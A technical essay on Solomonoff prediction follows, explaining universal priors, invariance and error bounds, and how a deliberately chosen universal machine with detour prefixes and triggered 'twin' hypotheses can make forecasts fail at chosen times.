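# How Solomonoff-style predictors withstand malicious or badly chosen universal machines

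## How Solomonoff prediction works and what its guarantee covers

Solomonoff prediction, or Solomonoff induction, is a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. It treats every computer program that could have printed the data as a possible explanation, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next symbol from the combined weight of all these programs. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it solves the problem of formalising inductive inference, while Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that there can be no truly universal prediction method. No program can compute its forecasts exactly, so it serves mainly as an ideal against which to measure real learning systems.

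The weights depend on program length, which depends on the machine that runs the programs. A rule that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. According to Sterkenburg, many people regard this dependence as a main challenge for the theory. The usual reply is a theorem that limits how much total error a change of machine can add. The theorem's exact scope determines whether that limit is reassuring when the machine is badly chosen or was chosen to mislead.

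### From coin flips to a forecast

The task is to predict a string of bits. The predictor assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1 before it receives each bit, then moves on to the next. One can encode most learning problems this way. For example, Rathmanner and Hutter recast classification and curve fitting as sequence prediction.

The programs run on a *monotone machine*. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2008) describes a version with an input tape that the machine can only read forwards, an output tape that it can only write forwards, and a work tape on which it can move both ways. The machine can't change output it has already written, so further input can only extend that output.

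A *universal machine* is a monotone machine that can imitate every other monotone machine. For each machine there is one fixed prefix, and after reading it the universal machine treats the rest of its input just as the imitated machine would (Sterkenburg 2018, *Universal Prediction*). Some sources use a weaker definition, which only requires that translated programs grow by no more than a constant. The prefixes have to mark their own end so that the universal machine can detect where the program starts. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, does this by writing the length of each machine's description in front of it.

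Now fill the input tape with fair coin flips. The *universal prior* of a string $x$, written $M(x)$, is the probability that the universal machine then prints something beginning with $x$. A particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up on the tape with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$M(x)=\sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ and the sum runs over the minimal programs for $x$: those that make the machine print $x$, but would no longer do so without their last bit. The restriction prevents double counting. To forecast, one divides. The probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

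A toy machine with five programs shows the arithmetic. The machine prints nothing for any input that doesn't begin with one of these programs. Suppose the predictor has seen 0101 so far.

| Code | What the machine prints | Weight after 0101 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 010101… for ever | 1/4 | 0 |
| 010 | 0000… for ever | none: the second bit refuted it | – |
| 0110 | 0101, then 1s for ever | 1/16 | 1 |
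| 10000 | 0101, then nothing more | 1/32 | – |
| 01110 | a copy of the input bits that follow | 1/512 | 0 or 1 equally |

The last program's code has five bits, but it prints 0101 only if the next four coin flips are 0101, so the minimal program has nine bits and its weight is $2^{-9}$.

Adding up the column gives $M(0101)=177/512$, or about 0.346. The alternating program and half of the copying program's weight continue with a 0, so $M(01010)=257/1024$. In the same way, $M(01011)=65/1024$. The forecast is therefore 0.726 for a 0 and 0.184 for a 1. If a 0 arrives, the program that switches to 1s drops out, the alternating program holds over 99 per cent of the remaining weight, and the next forecast gives the correct bit, 1, a probability of 0.998.

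The two forecasts add up to only 0.91. The missing 0.09 belongs to the program that prints 0101 and then keeps running without printing anything more. A probability assignment that can lose probability in this way, so that $M(x0)+M(x1)$ may be smaller than $M(x)$, is a *semimeasure*. Programs that stop printing can't simply be excluded, because no general procedure can tell a program that has stalled for good from one that is still working. Sterkenburg's thesis explains that no computable list contains exactly the computable probability assignments, but there is a computable list of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. Solomonoff corrects for the missing probability afterwards by dividing each forecast by the sum of the two, which gives 0.80 and 0.20 in the toy case. This can only raise the probability of whatever bit comes next, so an upper limit on the losses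 of the original forecasts also holds for the corrected ones.

### The same predictor as a weighted mixture

The copying program is in effect a probabilistic hypothesis: the data are coin flips. Its weight before any data is $2^{-5}$, and it gives each string of four bits the probability $2^{-4}$. The same bookkeeping works for a full universal machine. Group the random inputs by the prefix with which they start, and the universal prior becomes

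$$M(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad w_i=2^{-|z_i|}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the prefix for the $i$-th monotone machine, and $\nu_i(x)$ is the probability that this machine prints something beginning with $x$ when its input is coin flips. Each $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis about how the data arise. Dividing $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$ amounts to ordinary Bayesian updating. Each hypothesis starts with weight $w_i$, gains or loses weight according to the probability it assigned to the data, and contributes to the forecast in proportion to its updated weight.

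Sterkenburg's thesis proves that, for a suitable fixed list of hypotheses, every universal prior is a mixture of those hypotheses with computable positive weights that add up to one, and that every such mixture is the universal prior of some universal machine. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing prior weights. An adversary who picks the machine can assign the weights almost freely, as long as they are computable and no hypothesis gets zero.

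### The error bound

The guarantee depends on how hard the true source is to describe. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A source $\mu$ is a computable rule that assigns probabilities to the next bit, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest input after which the universal machine turns all further coin flips into data distributed according to $\mu$. If the source is deterministic, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Solomonoff had the concept before Kolmogorov published it. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* records that he introduced it as an auxiliary step towards the universal prior.

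With probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$ the coin flips begin with that shortest input, and from then on the output follows $\mu$. Hence, for every string $x$,

$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

This is the *dominance* inequality, and it holds exactly under the definition of $K$ just given. Rathmanner and Hutter instead use the standard definition of $K$ and set the weight of each hypothesis to $2^{-K}$, and their version of the inequality includes a constant factor.

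Errors come in the currency of *log loss*: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A forecast of one half costs 1 bit, and a forecast of 1/1024 for the thing that then occurs costs 10 bits. Because successive forecasts multiply to $M(x)$, their log losses add up to $-\log_2 M(x)$. Taking logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality gives

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu).$$

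The left side is the predictor's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew $\mu$ from the start. The predictor's loss exceeds that person's by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence runs. This maximum is the *error budget*. In the toy example, the alternating sequence has a two-bit program, and the total loss after 01010 is 1.99 bits.

The derivation does not assume that $\mu$ produced the data. In a 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg therefore interprets the inequality as a comparison between predictors: on any sequence, the mixture loses at most a fixed number of bits more than a given member of the pool. For example, if a deterministic source has a 1,000-bit program, the predictor can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, because each such miss adds at least 1 bit to its loss.

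Solomonoff stated his own theorem in squared errors, and authors define these in more than one way. From here on, the squared error of a forecast is the square of the difference between the predictor's probability for a 1 and the true source's probability for a 1. Solomonoff's 2008 paper uses this version. Rathmanner and Hutter add up the squares for both possible next bits, which roughly doubles the figure. To get from log loss to squared error, take the expected extra log loss at a single step, measured in natural units (with $\ln$ in place of $\log_2$). By a standard inequality it is at least twice the squared error. Summing over all steps, and taking the average over data that really do come from $\mu$,

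$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{t}\bigl(M(1\mid x_1\ldots x_t)-\mu(1\mid x_1\ldots x_t)\bigr)^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\,K(\mu)\ln 2\;\approx\;0.35\,K(\mu).$$

The infinite sum has a finite total, so the errors go to zero with probability 1. Unlike the log-loss inequality, this one requires $\mu$ to be the actual source.

### Where the machine enters

$K(\mu)$ carries a hidden subscript, the universal machine. Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines, and let $c$ be the length of the prefix that makes $V$ imitate $U$. This is the *machine constant*. Any program for $U$ becomes a program for $V$ once the prefix stands in front of it, so

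$$K_V(\mu)\;\le\;K_U(\mu)+c \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_V(x)\;\ge\;2^{-c}\,M_U(x).$$

The first inequality is the *invariance theorem*. A predictor built on $V$ has a total expected extra loss of at most $K_U(\mu)+c$ bits, and a total expected squared error of at most $\tfrac12(K_U(\mu)+c)\ln 2$. If a source takes 500 bits to describe on a sensible machine, and the machine in use needs 10,000 bits to imitate the sensible one, the bound on extra loss can rise from 500 to 10,500 bits. The bound is still finite, so the average extra loss per predicted bit goes to zero as the sequence grows.

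The choice of machine can turn a good forecast into a bad one, although people sometimes take the theorem to mean that the choice hardly matters. If we swap two of the toy machine's codes, so that the alternating program gets 0110 and the program that switches to 1s gets 00, the forecast for a 0 after 0101 falls from 0.73 to 0.18. The swap changes the length of each program's code by only two bits, and the total loss on 01010 accordingly rises by just under two bits, from 1.99 to 3.98. All of that increase falls on the fifth bit.

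Sterkenburg points out that it also matters whether the machines or the sequence are fixed first. For two fixed machines, the constant bounding the difference between their complexities becomes negligible relative to the length of the data as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, one can choose machines that make the difference arbitrarily large. A designer who knows roughly what data the predictor will receive is in this second position. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge, although both must converge to the truth on data from a computable source.

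Lang also shows that some pairs of universal machines have mixtures that agree up to a constant factor, while their weights for the same hypotheses do not agree up to any constant factor. Here, a hypothesis's weight is the probability that random input begins with a prefix naming it directly. An argument that assumes a hypothesis has roughly a certain share of the prior must therefore specify the machine.

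### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the predictor's total error but doesn't determine how that error is distributed across forecasts. A predictor can satisfy a bound of 1,000 bits while making many small errors over its first few thousand forecasts, or while predicting almost perfectly for a century and then, on one day, giving a probability of $2^{-900}$ to what happens. Because the total is finite, the error is below $1/n$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, where $n$ is the number of bits seen, as Rathmanner and Hutter state for deterministic sequences. Solomonoff's 2008 claim that the errors in the individual bits must shrink faster than $1/n$ is too strong.

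The exceptions occur even in a sequence consisting only of 1s. Rathmanner and Hutter give the probability of a 0 after $n$ ones as $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of the number $n$. Most numbers near a million have no description much shorter than their own digits, but $2^{20}$ does, so the probability of a 0 jumps there. A number of the form $n=2^k$ can be described by specifying $k$, which takes about $2\log_2 k$ bits, so the probability of a 0 is at least of the order of $1/k^2$. At $n=2^{1000}$ this is one in a million, up to the constant factor, whereas $1/n$ is about one in $10^{301}$. Rathmanner and Hutter see some sense in being cautious at simple numbers. But which numbers count as simple depends on the machine, so the points at which the predictor gives a 0 a higher probability do too.

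The error sum includes only forecasts made after histories that actually occur, so the bound does not constrain what the predictor would have output after any other history. Solomonoff discusses a similar case, in which a system answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and is then asked about linguistics. His theorem still holds, because the source to be described is now one that answers both kinds of question. That source has a longer description, which raises the bound on total error and allows a new round of errors. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also means that a long clean record in algebra is no evidence of how accurate the first answer in linguistics will be.

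The bound also assumes that the predictor learns each outcome before making its next forecast, as in the set-up that Sterkenburg describes. The derivation relies on this because the log losses add up to $-\log_2 M(x)$ only if every forecast takes the true earlier bits into account. A false hypothesis loses weight only when an outcome contradicts it. On the swapped toy machine, the program that switches to 1s holds 72 per cent of the weight after 0101. One more observed bit would remove it, but if the predictor never sees that bit, the program keeps its share and the predictor can repeat the same bad forecast each time it is asked. For forecasts that reach far ahead, there is a weaker result. Rathmanner and Hutter note that, on data from a computable source, the predictor's probabilities for the entire future eventually converge to the true ones, though the theorem sets no limit on how long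 this takes.

An *unlucky machine* assigns short codes to programs arbitrarily. It may use up much of the error budget, but it isn't designed to cause any particular error. A *malicious machine* is one that someone designed to make chosen predictions false. For instance, the designer might require a long extra prefix before ordinary programs run (a *detour*) and give short codes to hypotheses that match the ordinary ones until a chosen moment (*twins*).

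## What a hostile machine can do to the standard predictor

A designer can spoil a Solomonoff predictor by taking an ordinary universal machine $U$ and putting a short gate in front of its input. The resulting machine is still universal, and the guarantees of the previous section still hold for it, but its predictor can become almost certain of something false at a time the designer chose in advance.

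### The detour and its price

The new machine $V$ reads the first $k$ bits of its input without printing anything. If all $k$ bits are zero, it runs $U$ on the rest of the input. Otherwise it runs a hostile routine, which may use the rest of the input as random bits.

On random input, the $k$ zeros come up with probability $2^{-k}$. So for every non-empty string $x$,

$$M_V(x)\;=\;2^{-k}M_U(x)\;+\;(1-2^{-k})\,H(x),$$

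where $H(x)$ is the probability that the hostile routine prints something beginning with $x$. With $k=10$, the ordinary machine keeps a share of 1/1024 and the hostile routine gets everything else.

$V$ is still universal, because if a prefix $z$ makes $U$ imitate some machine, then $k$ zeros followed by $z$ make $V$ imitate it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of this, which they use against agents that act on their forecasts. If $\xi$ is a universal mixture and $\rho$ is any hypothesis from its pool, then $q\xi+q'\rho$ is also a universal mixture for all rational numbers $q>0$ and $q'\ge 0$ with $q+q'\le 1$. This holds because each hypothesis keeps $q$ times its old weight and $\rho$ gains an extra $q'$, so no weight falls to zero. The lemma sets no minimum for $q$, so the designer can make the ordinary share as small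 as they like.

The $k$ zeros are the prefix that makes $V$ imitate $U$, so the inequality for a change of machine holds with $c=k$. In terms of log loss,

$$-\log_2 M_V(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 M_U(x)+k.$$

Whatever the hostile routine does, it adds at most $k$ bits of log loss to what $U$'s predictor actually loses, which may be far less than that predictor's error budget. This holds for every sequence, computable or not. It is an instance of the theorem Sterkenburg uses to limit a mixture's extra loss, relative to a member, to minus the logarithm of that member's weight. Here the member is the whole predictor built on $U$, which can belong to the pool because the pool includes universal predictors.

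However, the designer also chooses $k$ and can easily build a long detour, because the instruction "read a million bits" is hardly longer than "read twenty bits". One of Leike and Hutter's machines puts $m$ extra bits in front of every program. Running the good machine on this bad machine takes $m$ extra bits, but running the bad machine on the good machine takes only a fixed number of bits plus $K(m)$, which grows at most roughly like the logarithm of $m$.

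A crude hostile routine, such as one that prints only 0s, wastes the $k$ bits because it causes only one large error. The predictor gives the first 1 in the data a probability below $2^{-k}$. From then on $H(x)=0$, so the factor $2^{-k}$ cancels in the ratio $M_V(x1)/M_V(x)$, and $V$'s predictor makes exactly the same forecasts as $U$'s. In most data the first 1 comes within a few steps. To do harm later, the routine has to agree with the data until then.

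### Twins for every program at once

Nelson Goodman described a hypothesis of this kind in 1955. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not yet been observed. Every green emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies the example to universal machines. In Python, a program that prints 0s for ever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, because the second needs a counter. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the program that switches to 1s is shorter, because program length depends on which operations the language treats as basic.

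The grue hypothesis is a twin of the green one. A twin's *trigger* is the condition under which it departs from the hypothesis it copies. For grue, the trigger is the date after which it predicts that new emeralds will be blue.

To favour one particular twin, the designer would have to know roughly what the data will look like. The designer can avoid this by making twins of all programs at once. The hostile routine runs $U$ on the rest of the input and copies its output bit by bit, except that it flips bit $t$. Every program that runs on $U$ now has two kinds of code on $V$. After $k$ zeros the program behaves normally, and after any other $k$ bits it does so except at bit $t$. The designer has to choose $t$, but doesn't need to know which program will fit the data.

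For strings shorter than $t$ bits the routine is as likely to print $x$ as $U$ is, so $H(x)=M_U(x)$, and the formula for $V$ collapses to $M_V(x)=M_U(x)$. Up to that point the two predictors make identical forecasts, and nobody can tell them apart by comparing their records. The hostile routine's share of the weight after $x$ is

$$\frac{(1-2^{-k})\,H(x)}{M_V(x)}\;=\;1-2^{-k},$$

exactly what it was before any data came in. Leike and Hutter rely on the same cancellation in their proof about agents.

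At step $t$ the forecasts separate. If $U$'s predictor gives the true bit a probability of $u$, then $V$'s predictor gives it

$$2^{-k}u+(1-2^{-k})(1-u).$$

When $u$ is close to 1, this is about $2^{-k}+(1-u)$. When the data are fair coin tosses, $u$ is one half and flipping changes nothing. So flipping works only on data that an ordinary predictor can predict, and that predictor's confidence limits the error.

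A flip at a single time $t$ can never lengthen the shortest program for the true sequence by much more than $K(t)$ bits plus a constant, however large $k$ is. One program for $U$ computes the true sequence but flips bit $t$ itself, so when the hostile routine runs it, the two flips cancel and the output is correct. This program avoids the detour and is only about $K(t)$ bits, plus a constant, longer than the program without the flip. The bound fits with the estimate that an ordinary predictor gives the wrong bit at step $n$ a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, which Rathmanner and Hutter extend from a run of 1s to any computable sequence, up to a factor that depends on the sequence. The flip may therefore achieve little at a step with a short description. Most steps near $2^{50}$ have a complexity of about 50 bits or more, and at those steps a detour of twenty bits takes full effect on a reasonably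 simple sequence.

The designer can avoid the limit by replacing the output instead of flipping it. The routine copies $U$ for $t-1$ bits and then prints a fixed text $y$, regardless of the program's remaining output. If the first bit of $y$ is false, the true bit gets a probability of exactly $2^{-k}u$, and no program can undo the change. But the designer must know enough about the truth to choose a false $y$, whereas a flip automatically contradicts any confident forecast.

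A trigger can be any property of the output that a program can check, not just a date. The routine can test everything it has printed so far after each new bit. It might depart from $U$ only once the output contains a certain name or a question on a certain subject. Until then, the weights stay the same, by the same calculation as before.

A machine that goes silent at the trigger, however, does no damage if the predictor uses Solomonoff's correction. The probabilities for 0 and 1 are both multiplied by $2^{-k}$. Dividing each by their sum cancels this factor, so the corrected forecasts are the same as $U$'s.

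### How far twenty bits go

The following calculation is not from the literature, but it uses only the formulas above. Let $k=20$, and assume that $U$'s predictor has learned the sequence so well that, at the times in question, it gives a wrong next symbol a probability far below one in a million.

Suppose first that the designer wants many errors. He picks twenty times $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_{20}$ and builds $V$ so that it counts the zeros at the start of its input. If the first bit is a 1, $V$ runs $U$ and flips bit $t_1$ of the output. If the input starts with 01, $V$ flips bit $t_2$ instead, and so on up to nineteen zeros followed by a 1, when it flips bit $t_{20}$. After twenty zeros, $V$ runs $U$ unaltered. The altered versions of $U$ have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to $2^{-20}$, and the unaltered $U$ gets the remaining $2^{-20}$.

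At $t_1$, half of the weight predicts the true bit and half predicts the false one, so the forecast is one half. The outcome then eliminates the wrong twin. The twin with trigger $t_2$ holds 1/4, which is half of the remaining weight, so the forecast at $t_2$ is also one half. The pattern repeats until $t_{20}$, when the last twin and $U$ hold $2^{-20}$ each. By then the predictor has made twenty forecasts no better than coin flips, each with a log loss of one bit. The designer can space these twenty times however they like, and between them the predictor performs as well as $U$'s.

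If he wants a single large error instead, he gives the whole hostile weight of $1-2^{-20}$ to one twin. At that twin's trigger, the true bit gets a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

Other divisions are possible too, as long as the log losses add up to no more than $k$ bits.

| Probability given to the true bit | Cost per forecast, in bits | Number of such forecasts within 20 bits |
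|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 131 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 20 |
| 1/10 | 3.32 | 6 |
| 1/1,000 | 9.97 | 2 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 1 |

The most harmful schedule depends on how people use the forecasts. If someone guesses each bit at random using the predictor's probabilities, the 131 slightly doubtful forecasts lead to about 13 wrong guesses on average, the twenty coin flips to ten, and the single confident error to one. Thirteen is close to the maximum, because for deterministic sources Rathmanner and Hutter bound the sum of all the probabilities that the predictor ever gives to wrong bits by $\ln 2$ times the length of the program. Each bit of detour therefore adds at most 0.69 to that sum, and twenty bits add at most 13.9.

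A single error can also span many bits. Suppose the twin replaces the output with a false text $y$ of a million bits, and just before the trigger someone asks the predictor for the next million bits in one request. The predictor gives $y$ a probability of at least $1-2^{-20}$. If the first actual bit differs from the first bit of $y$, the predictor loses twenty bits and rules out the twin. The person who asked has already received an entire false document, but the log loss is the same as for one wrong bit.

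### Why more data correct an unlucky machine only

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of universal machine is a problem only for short sequences. They grant that for any short string $x$ and any continuation $y$, there is a machine that makes $y$ the predicted continuation. As $x$ gets longer, they write, the prediction becomes independent of the machine, and they suggest lengthening $x$ with background knowledge.

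If we fix two machines and let the data grow, the choice between them essentially stops mattering. Neth sets out a theorem that any two universal priors, once corrected to be proper probabilities, almost surely come to agree on everything, including questions about the entire future. The theorem requires that neither prior assigns zero probability to anything that has positive probability under the other, and the machine constant guarantees this.

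But the construction of a twin does not require $x$ to be short. For a record of $n$ bits, the designer sets the trigger at step $n+1$. A detour of twenty bits is enough whether $n$ is ten thousand or a trillion, provided that the ordinary predictor is sure of the next bit or that the designer knows which bit would be false. So no length guarantees that a sequence is safe from every universal machine, even if we admit only machines that can imitate $U$ with a twenty-bit prefix. Rathmanner and Hutter's claim is true of each pair of machines after some point, but the designer decides where that point lies. Convergence in the long run does not resolve the worry about the short run, which lasts until the trigger when a twin is present. As Neth concedes, convergence gives no reason to expect green rather than grue after any finite number of green emeralds.

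The claim describes an unlucky machine much better. Suppose such a machine happens to give a weight of $1-2^{-20}$ to some arbitrary hypothesis, which gives each observed bit half the probability that $U$'s predictor does. The odds against $U$ start at about a million to one, and every observation halves them. After 20 observations they are even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in $U$'s favour. If the arbitrary hypothesis is less inaccurate, the odds take longer to shift in $U$'s favour, but they still do. At nine tenths of the probability per bit, they become even after about 130 observations. A twin gives every observed bit the same probability as its original, so the odds are still about a million to one after a trillion observations.

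Sterkenburg's bound also limits the damage still possible after a given history, if we replace the prior weights with the current ones. From that point on, the predictor can lose at most $-\log_2 w$ bits more than $U$'s predictor, where $w$ is the current weight of $U$. In the example of the unlucky machine, $w$ is about 0.999 after 30 observations, so the bound is little more than a thousandth of a bit. With a twin, $w$ is still $2^{-20}$, so the bound is still twenty bits. A long record without errors therefore doesn't show that the danger has passed, because the predictor would have used up the twenty bits by making errors.

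This qualifies another result that Rathmanner and Hutter present, a bound on future errors that takes the history into account. Their example is a sequence that repeats one image whose description takes a million bits. Before any data, the bound is on the order of a million, but after one copy of the image it falls to a small constant, because only the instruction to repeat the image remains to be described. However, the constant depends on the machine. On a machine with a detour, the instruction to repeat the image indefinitely may need the long prefix, while the instruction to repeat it until a certain moment is short.

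An unlucky machine may also prefer some twin to its original, but then the trigger's position is accidental. Suppose a predictor makes a million forecasts, one of which matters more than all the others together. A detour of twenty bits allows at most twenty coin-flip forecasts on a sequence that $U$'s predictor already predicts with near certainty. If the times of these bad forecasts are unrelated to the forecasts' importance, the chance that the crucial one is among them is at most one in 50,000. A malicious designer who knows which forecast is crucial can make sure it is one of the bad ones. The unlucky machine and the malicious one have the same machine constant and satisfy the same bound, so nobody can tell from the constant alone which of the two they have.

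### What a bounded total is worth

A defender of the standard predictor can answer that its total error is still bounded. Leike and Hutter, who otherwise emphasize the harm bad machines can do, accept this and conclude that prediction, in this sense, works on any universal machine.

The reply is correct, even for malicious machines. The designer can't avoid it by adding infinitely many twins, because the twins' weights must add up to less than one. Twins far down the list therefore have almost no weight, while $U$ keeps at least its original $2^{-k}$ on data that it predicts well. So the twins' shares at their triggers must shrink towards zero along the list.

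For some purposes, such as data compression, only the total loss matters. A compressor can use each forecast to encode the next bit, and the length of the compressed file is then the total log loss, up to a bit or two. With $k=20$, a hostile machine can make the file at most about twenty bits longer, wherever the bad forecasts occur, which is negligible for a file of a billion bits.

Losses can be much larger when the forecasts have unequal stakes. Suppose a wrong guess costs one dollar on an ordinary day and a million dollars on one particular day. Twenty coin-flip forecasts on ordinary days cost ten dollars on average. A single twin with its trigger on the particular day uses the same twenty bits but costs almost the full million. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed on this point. One cited the error bounds as grounds for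 trust, and another answered that a hypothesis's false predictions can be timed.

A bounded total is also of little use if the bound exceeds the number of forecasts anyone will ever make. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a deterministic sequence is longer than $m$ bits, nothing guarantees fewer than $m$ errors. A designer can exploit this with a simple routine that copies $U$ up to the trigger and then prints coin flips. At first the hostile routine holds nearly all the weight, so the forecasts are close to one half. Each observed bit then halves the odds in the routine's favour, and it takes about $k$ observations for $U$ to catch up. During that time the predictor is practically useless, and the designer didn't need to know anything about the data. If the predictor will make a billion forecasts in total, a detour of somewhat more than a billion zeros, with the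 trigger at the first step, spoils all of them. The machine is still universal, and its predictor would still converge to the truth if it ran long enough.

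## Programs that output probabilities instead of bits

The predictor attacked so far runs programs that print bits. Such a program can model a noisy source only by reading coin flips from the input tape and turning them into data. Alternatively, each program could output a probability for the next bit. This helps on a machine whose overhead grows with the data, but it doesn't protect against a detour of fixed length.

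Take a source of independent bits, each a 1 with probability 0.9, and a record of 1,000 bits with 900 ones. Someone who knew the source would give this record a probability of $2^{-469}$. Suppose a program text of 100 bits describes the source. There are three ways to build a predictor from this description:

- The *shortest-program predictor* uses only the shortest input that prints the record. It consists of the text and about 469 suitable coin flips, or 569 bits in all.
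- The standard predictor adds up the weights of all inputs that print the record. Inputs that begin with this text contribute about $2^{-569}$.
- A *distribution mixture* gives the text a weight of $2^{-100}$ and multiplies it by the probability that the program itself assigns to the record, $2^{-469}$. The product is again $2^{-569}$.

All three give the record nearly the same weight, but their forecasts can differ greatly.

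### Predicting from the shortest program

The shortest-program predictor comes closest to the usual advice to rely on the simplest explanation. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) examines how well it works. Let $Km(x)$ be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$, and let $m(x)=2^{-Km(x)}$. The forecast for a 1 after $x$ is $m(x1)/m(x)$. As with Solomonoff's correction, one can divide the forecasts for 0 and 1 by their sum so that they add up to 1.

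On a deterministic sequence, the uncorrected forecast for the true bit is 1 at all but finitely many steps. Program lengths are whole numbers, so this forecast is either 1 or at most one half. It falls below 1 only when the true bit makes the shortest program for the sequence so far longer, which happens at most as many times as there are bits in the shortest program for the whole sequence. But the false bit can also have a forecast of 1 at the same step, because $m(x0)+m(x1)$ may exceed $m(x)$.

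Hutter built a machine that exploits this. An input of $s$ zeros makes it print 0s forever. Every other $s$-bit input, except $s$ ones, encodes a number $t$ from 1 to $2^s-2$ and makes the machine print $t-1$ zeros and then a 1. After $s$ ones, the machine runs an ordinary universal machine on the remaining input. The all-zeros program therefore has a twin for each $t$, which first differs from it at step $t$ and has an equally short code.

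Suppose the data are all 0s. Each observation rules out one twin, but the next twin is just as short as the true program, so the corrected forecast is again one half. With $s=20$ this happens 1,048,574 times. The standard predictor does much better on the same machine because it accounts for how many programs agree. Before step $t$, about $2^s-t$ of the short programs still fit the data and only one of them predicts a 1, so the 1 gets probability about $1/(2^s-t)$. Hutter calculates that these probabilities add up to about $s\ln 2$, which is 13.9 for $s=20$.

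Random data cause persistent errors because the corrected forecasts can only be numbers of the form $1/(1+2^z)$ with an integer $z$, such as 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and 16/17. For a source with probability 0.9, the nearest forecast is 8/9, which is 0.011 too low. Hutter gives the example of a source with probability 5/12, for which every forecast is wrong by at least 1/12.

A badly chosen machine can make the bias larger. Hutter describes one that copies its input to the output but holds back each run of 1s until a 0 arrives. A string that ends in a 1 then needs one more input bit than the same string ending in a 0, so on fair coin tosses the predictor gives 0 a probability of 2/3. Suppose the loss is 1 for wrongly guessing 0 and 2/3 for wrongly guessing 1. On a fair coin, guessing 1 is better, with an expected loss of 1/3, but someone who trusts the forecast guesses 0 and loses 1/2 on average.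 Hutter makes the machine universal by having it run an ordinary machine after a prefix of $s+1$ zeros, and shows that the extra loss persists with high probability.

These failures occur even though $m$ and the universal prior $M$ agree up to a constant factor along almost every sequence from a computable source. Hutter cites a theorem of Levin for this. A constant factor is harmless for total log loss, but it can change every forecast. Hutter does not expect shortest-program prediction to fail on sequences that occur in practice, and he says modest extra assumptions might be enough to prove that it works.

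### Why bits and probabilities give the same priors

Summing over all programs removes these defects and makes it irrelevant whether the programs print bits or probabilities. Researchers had long known that the two constructions agree up to constant factors, but Hutter's results show that such agreement can mean little for forecasts. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved that the two constructions define exactly the same class of priors for machines that are universal in the sense used here.

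One half of the proof groups inputs by prefix in the familiar way. The other half constructs a machine from a mixture. A program approximates each weight from below and splits it into powers of one half. A weight of 5/16, for example, splits into 1/4 and 1/16, so the hypothesis receives a two-bit code and a four-bit code. A standard theorem guarantees enough codes, none of them the beginning of another, as long as the weights sum to at most one. After reading a code, the machine uses the rest of its random input to generate data from the hypothesis. The probability that random input selects a hypothesis is then exactly its weight.

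Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, found a gap in this second half. The construction produces a machine for every hypothesis, but its list may not include every monotone machine, so the result might not be universal. He closed the gap by inserting a known universal machine into the list where it generates the right distribution.

Sterkenburg also showed that one can replace the fair coin flips on the input tape with any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. If the universal machine then ranges over all those whose prefixes have positive probability under this source, the class of priors is the same as before.

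Suppose each input bit is a 1 with probability 0.9. A detour of twenty 1s then has a probability of 0.12 instead of one in a million, while a detour of twenty 0s has a probability of $10^{-20}$. Changing the input probabilities can therefore undo the harm from a particular hostile machine. But by the theorem, some other universal machine produces the same hostile prior from the new probabilities, so prescribing the input probabilities cannot exclude such priors.

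The theorem also matters for justifying the universal prior. Solomonoff appealed to the principle of indifference, because inputs of equal length are equally probable, and to Occam's razor, because shorter inputs are more probable. Both properties come from using fair coin flips as input, and Sterkenburg argues that they are artefacts of this one way of describing the priors.

Prescribing the form of the weights doesn't help either. Hutter argued that a mixture with weights $2^{-K(i)}$ is optimal, where $i$ is a hypothesis's number in the list. These weights are universal, meaning that no other permitted weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. But Sterkenburg shows that every universal mixture, including a hostile one, can be written with universal weights. The list of hypotheses includes the mixture with weights $2^{-K(i)}$ as a single entry, and one can distribute that entry's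 weight over its components without changing any forecast.

### The detour still works

An attack on the machine therefore has an exact counterpart in the weights of a mixture of distributions. The designer multiplies all the honest weights by $2^{-k}$ and assigns the remaining weight to twins. Each distribution program's twin outputs the same probabilities before step $t$ and swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1 at step $t$. The forecast at step $t$ is then the same as on the bit-printing machine with a detour. If $k=20$ and the honest mixture gives a 1 a probability of 0.9, the altered mixture is still universal but gives a 1 a probability of almost exactly 0.1.

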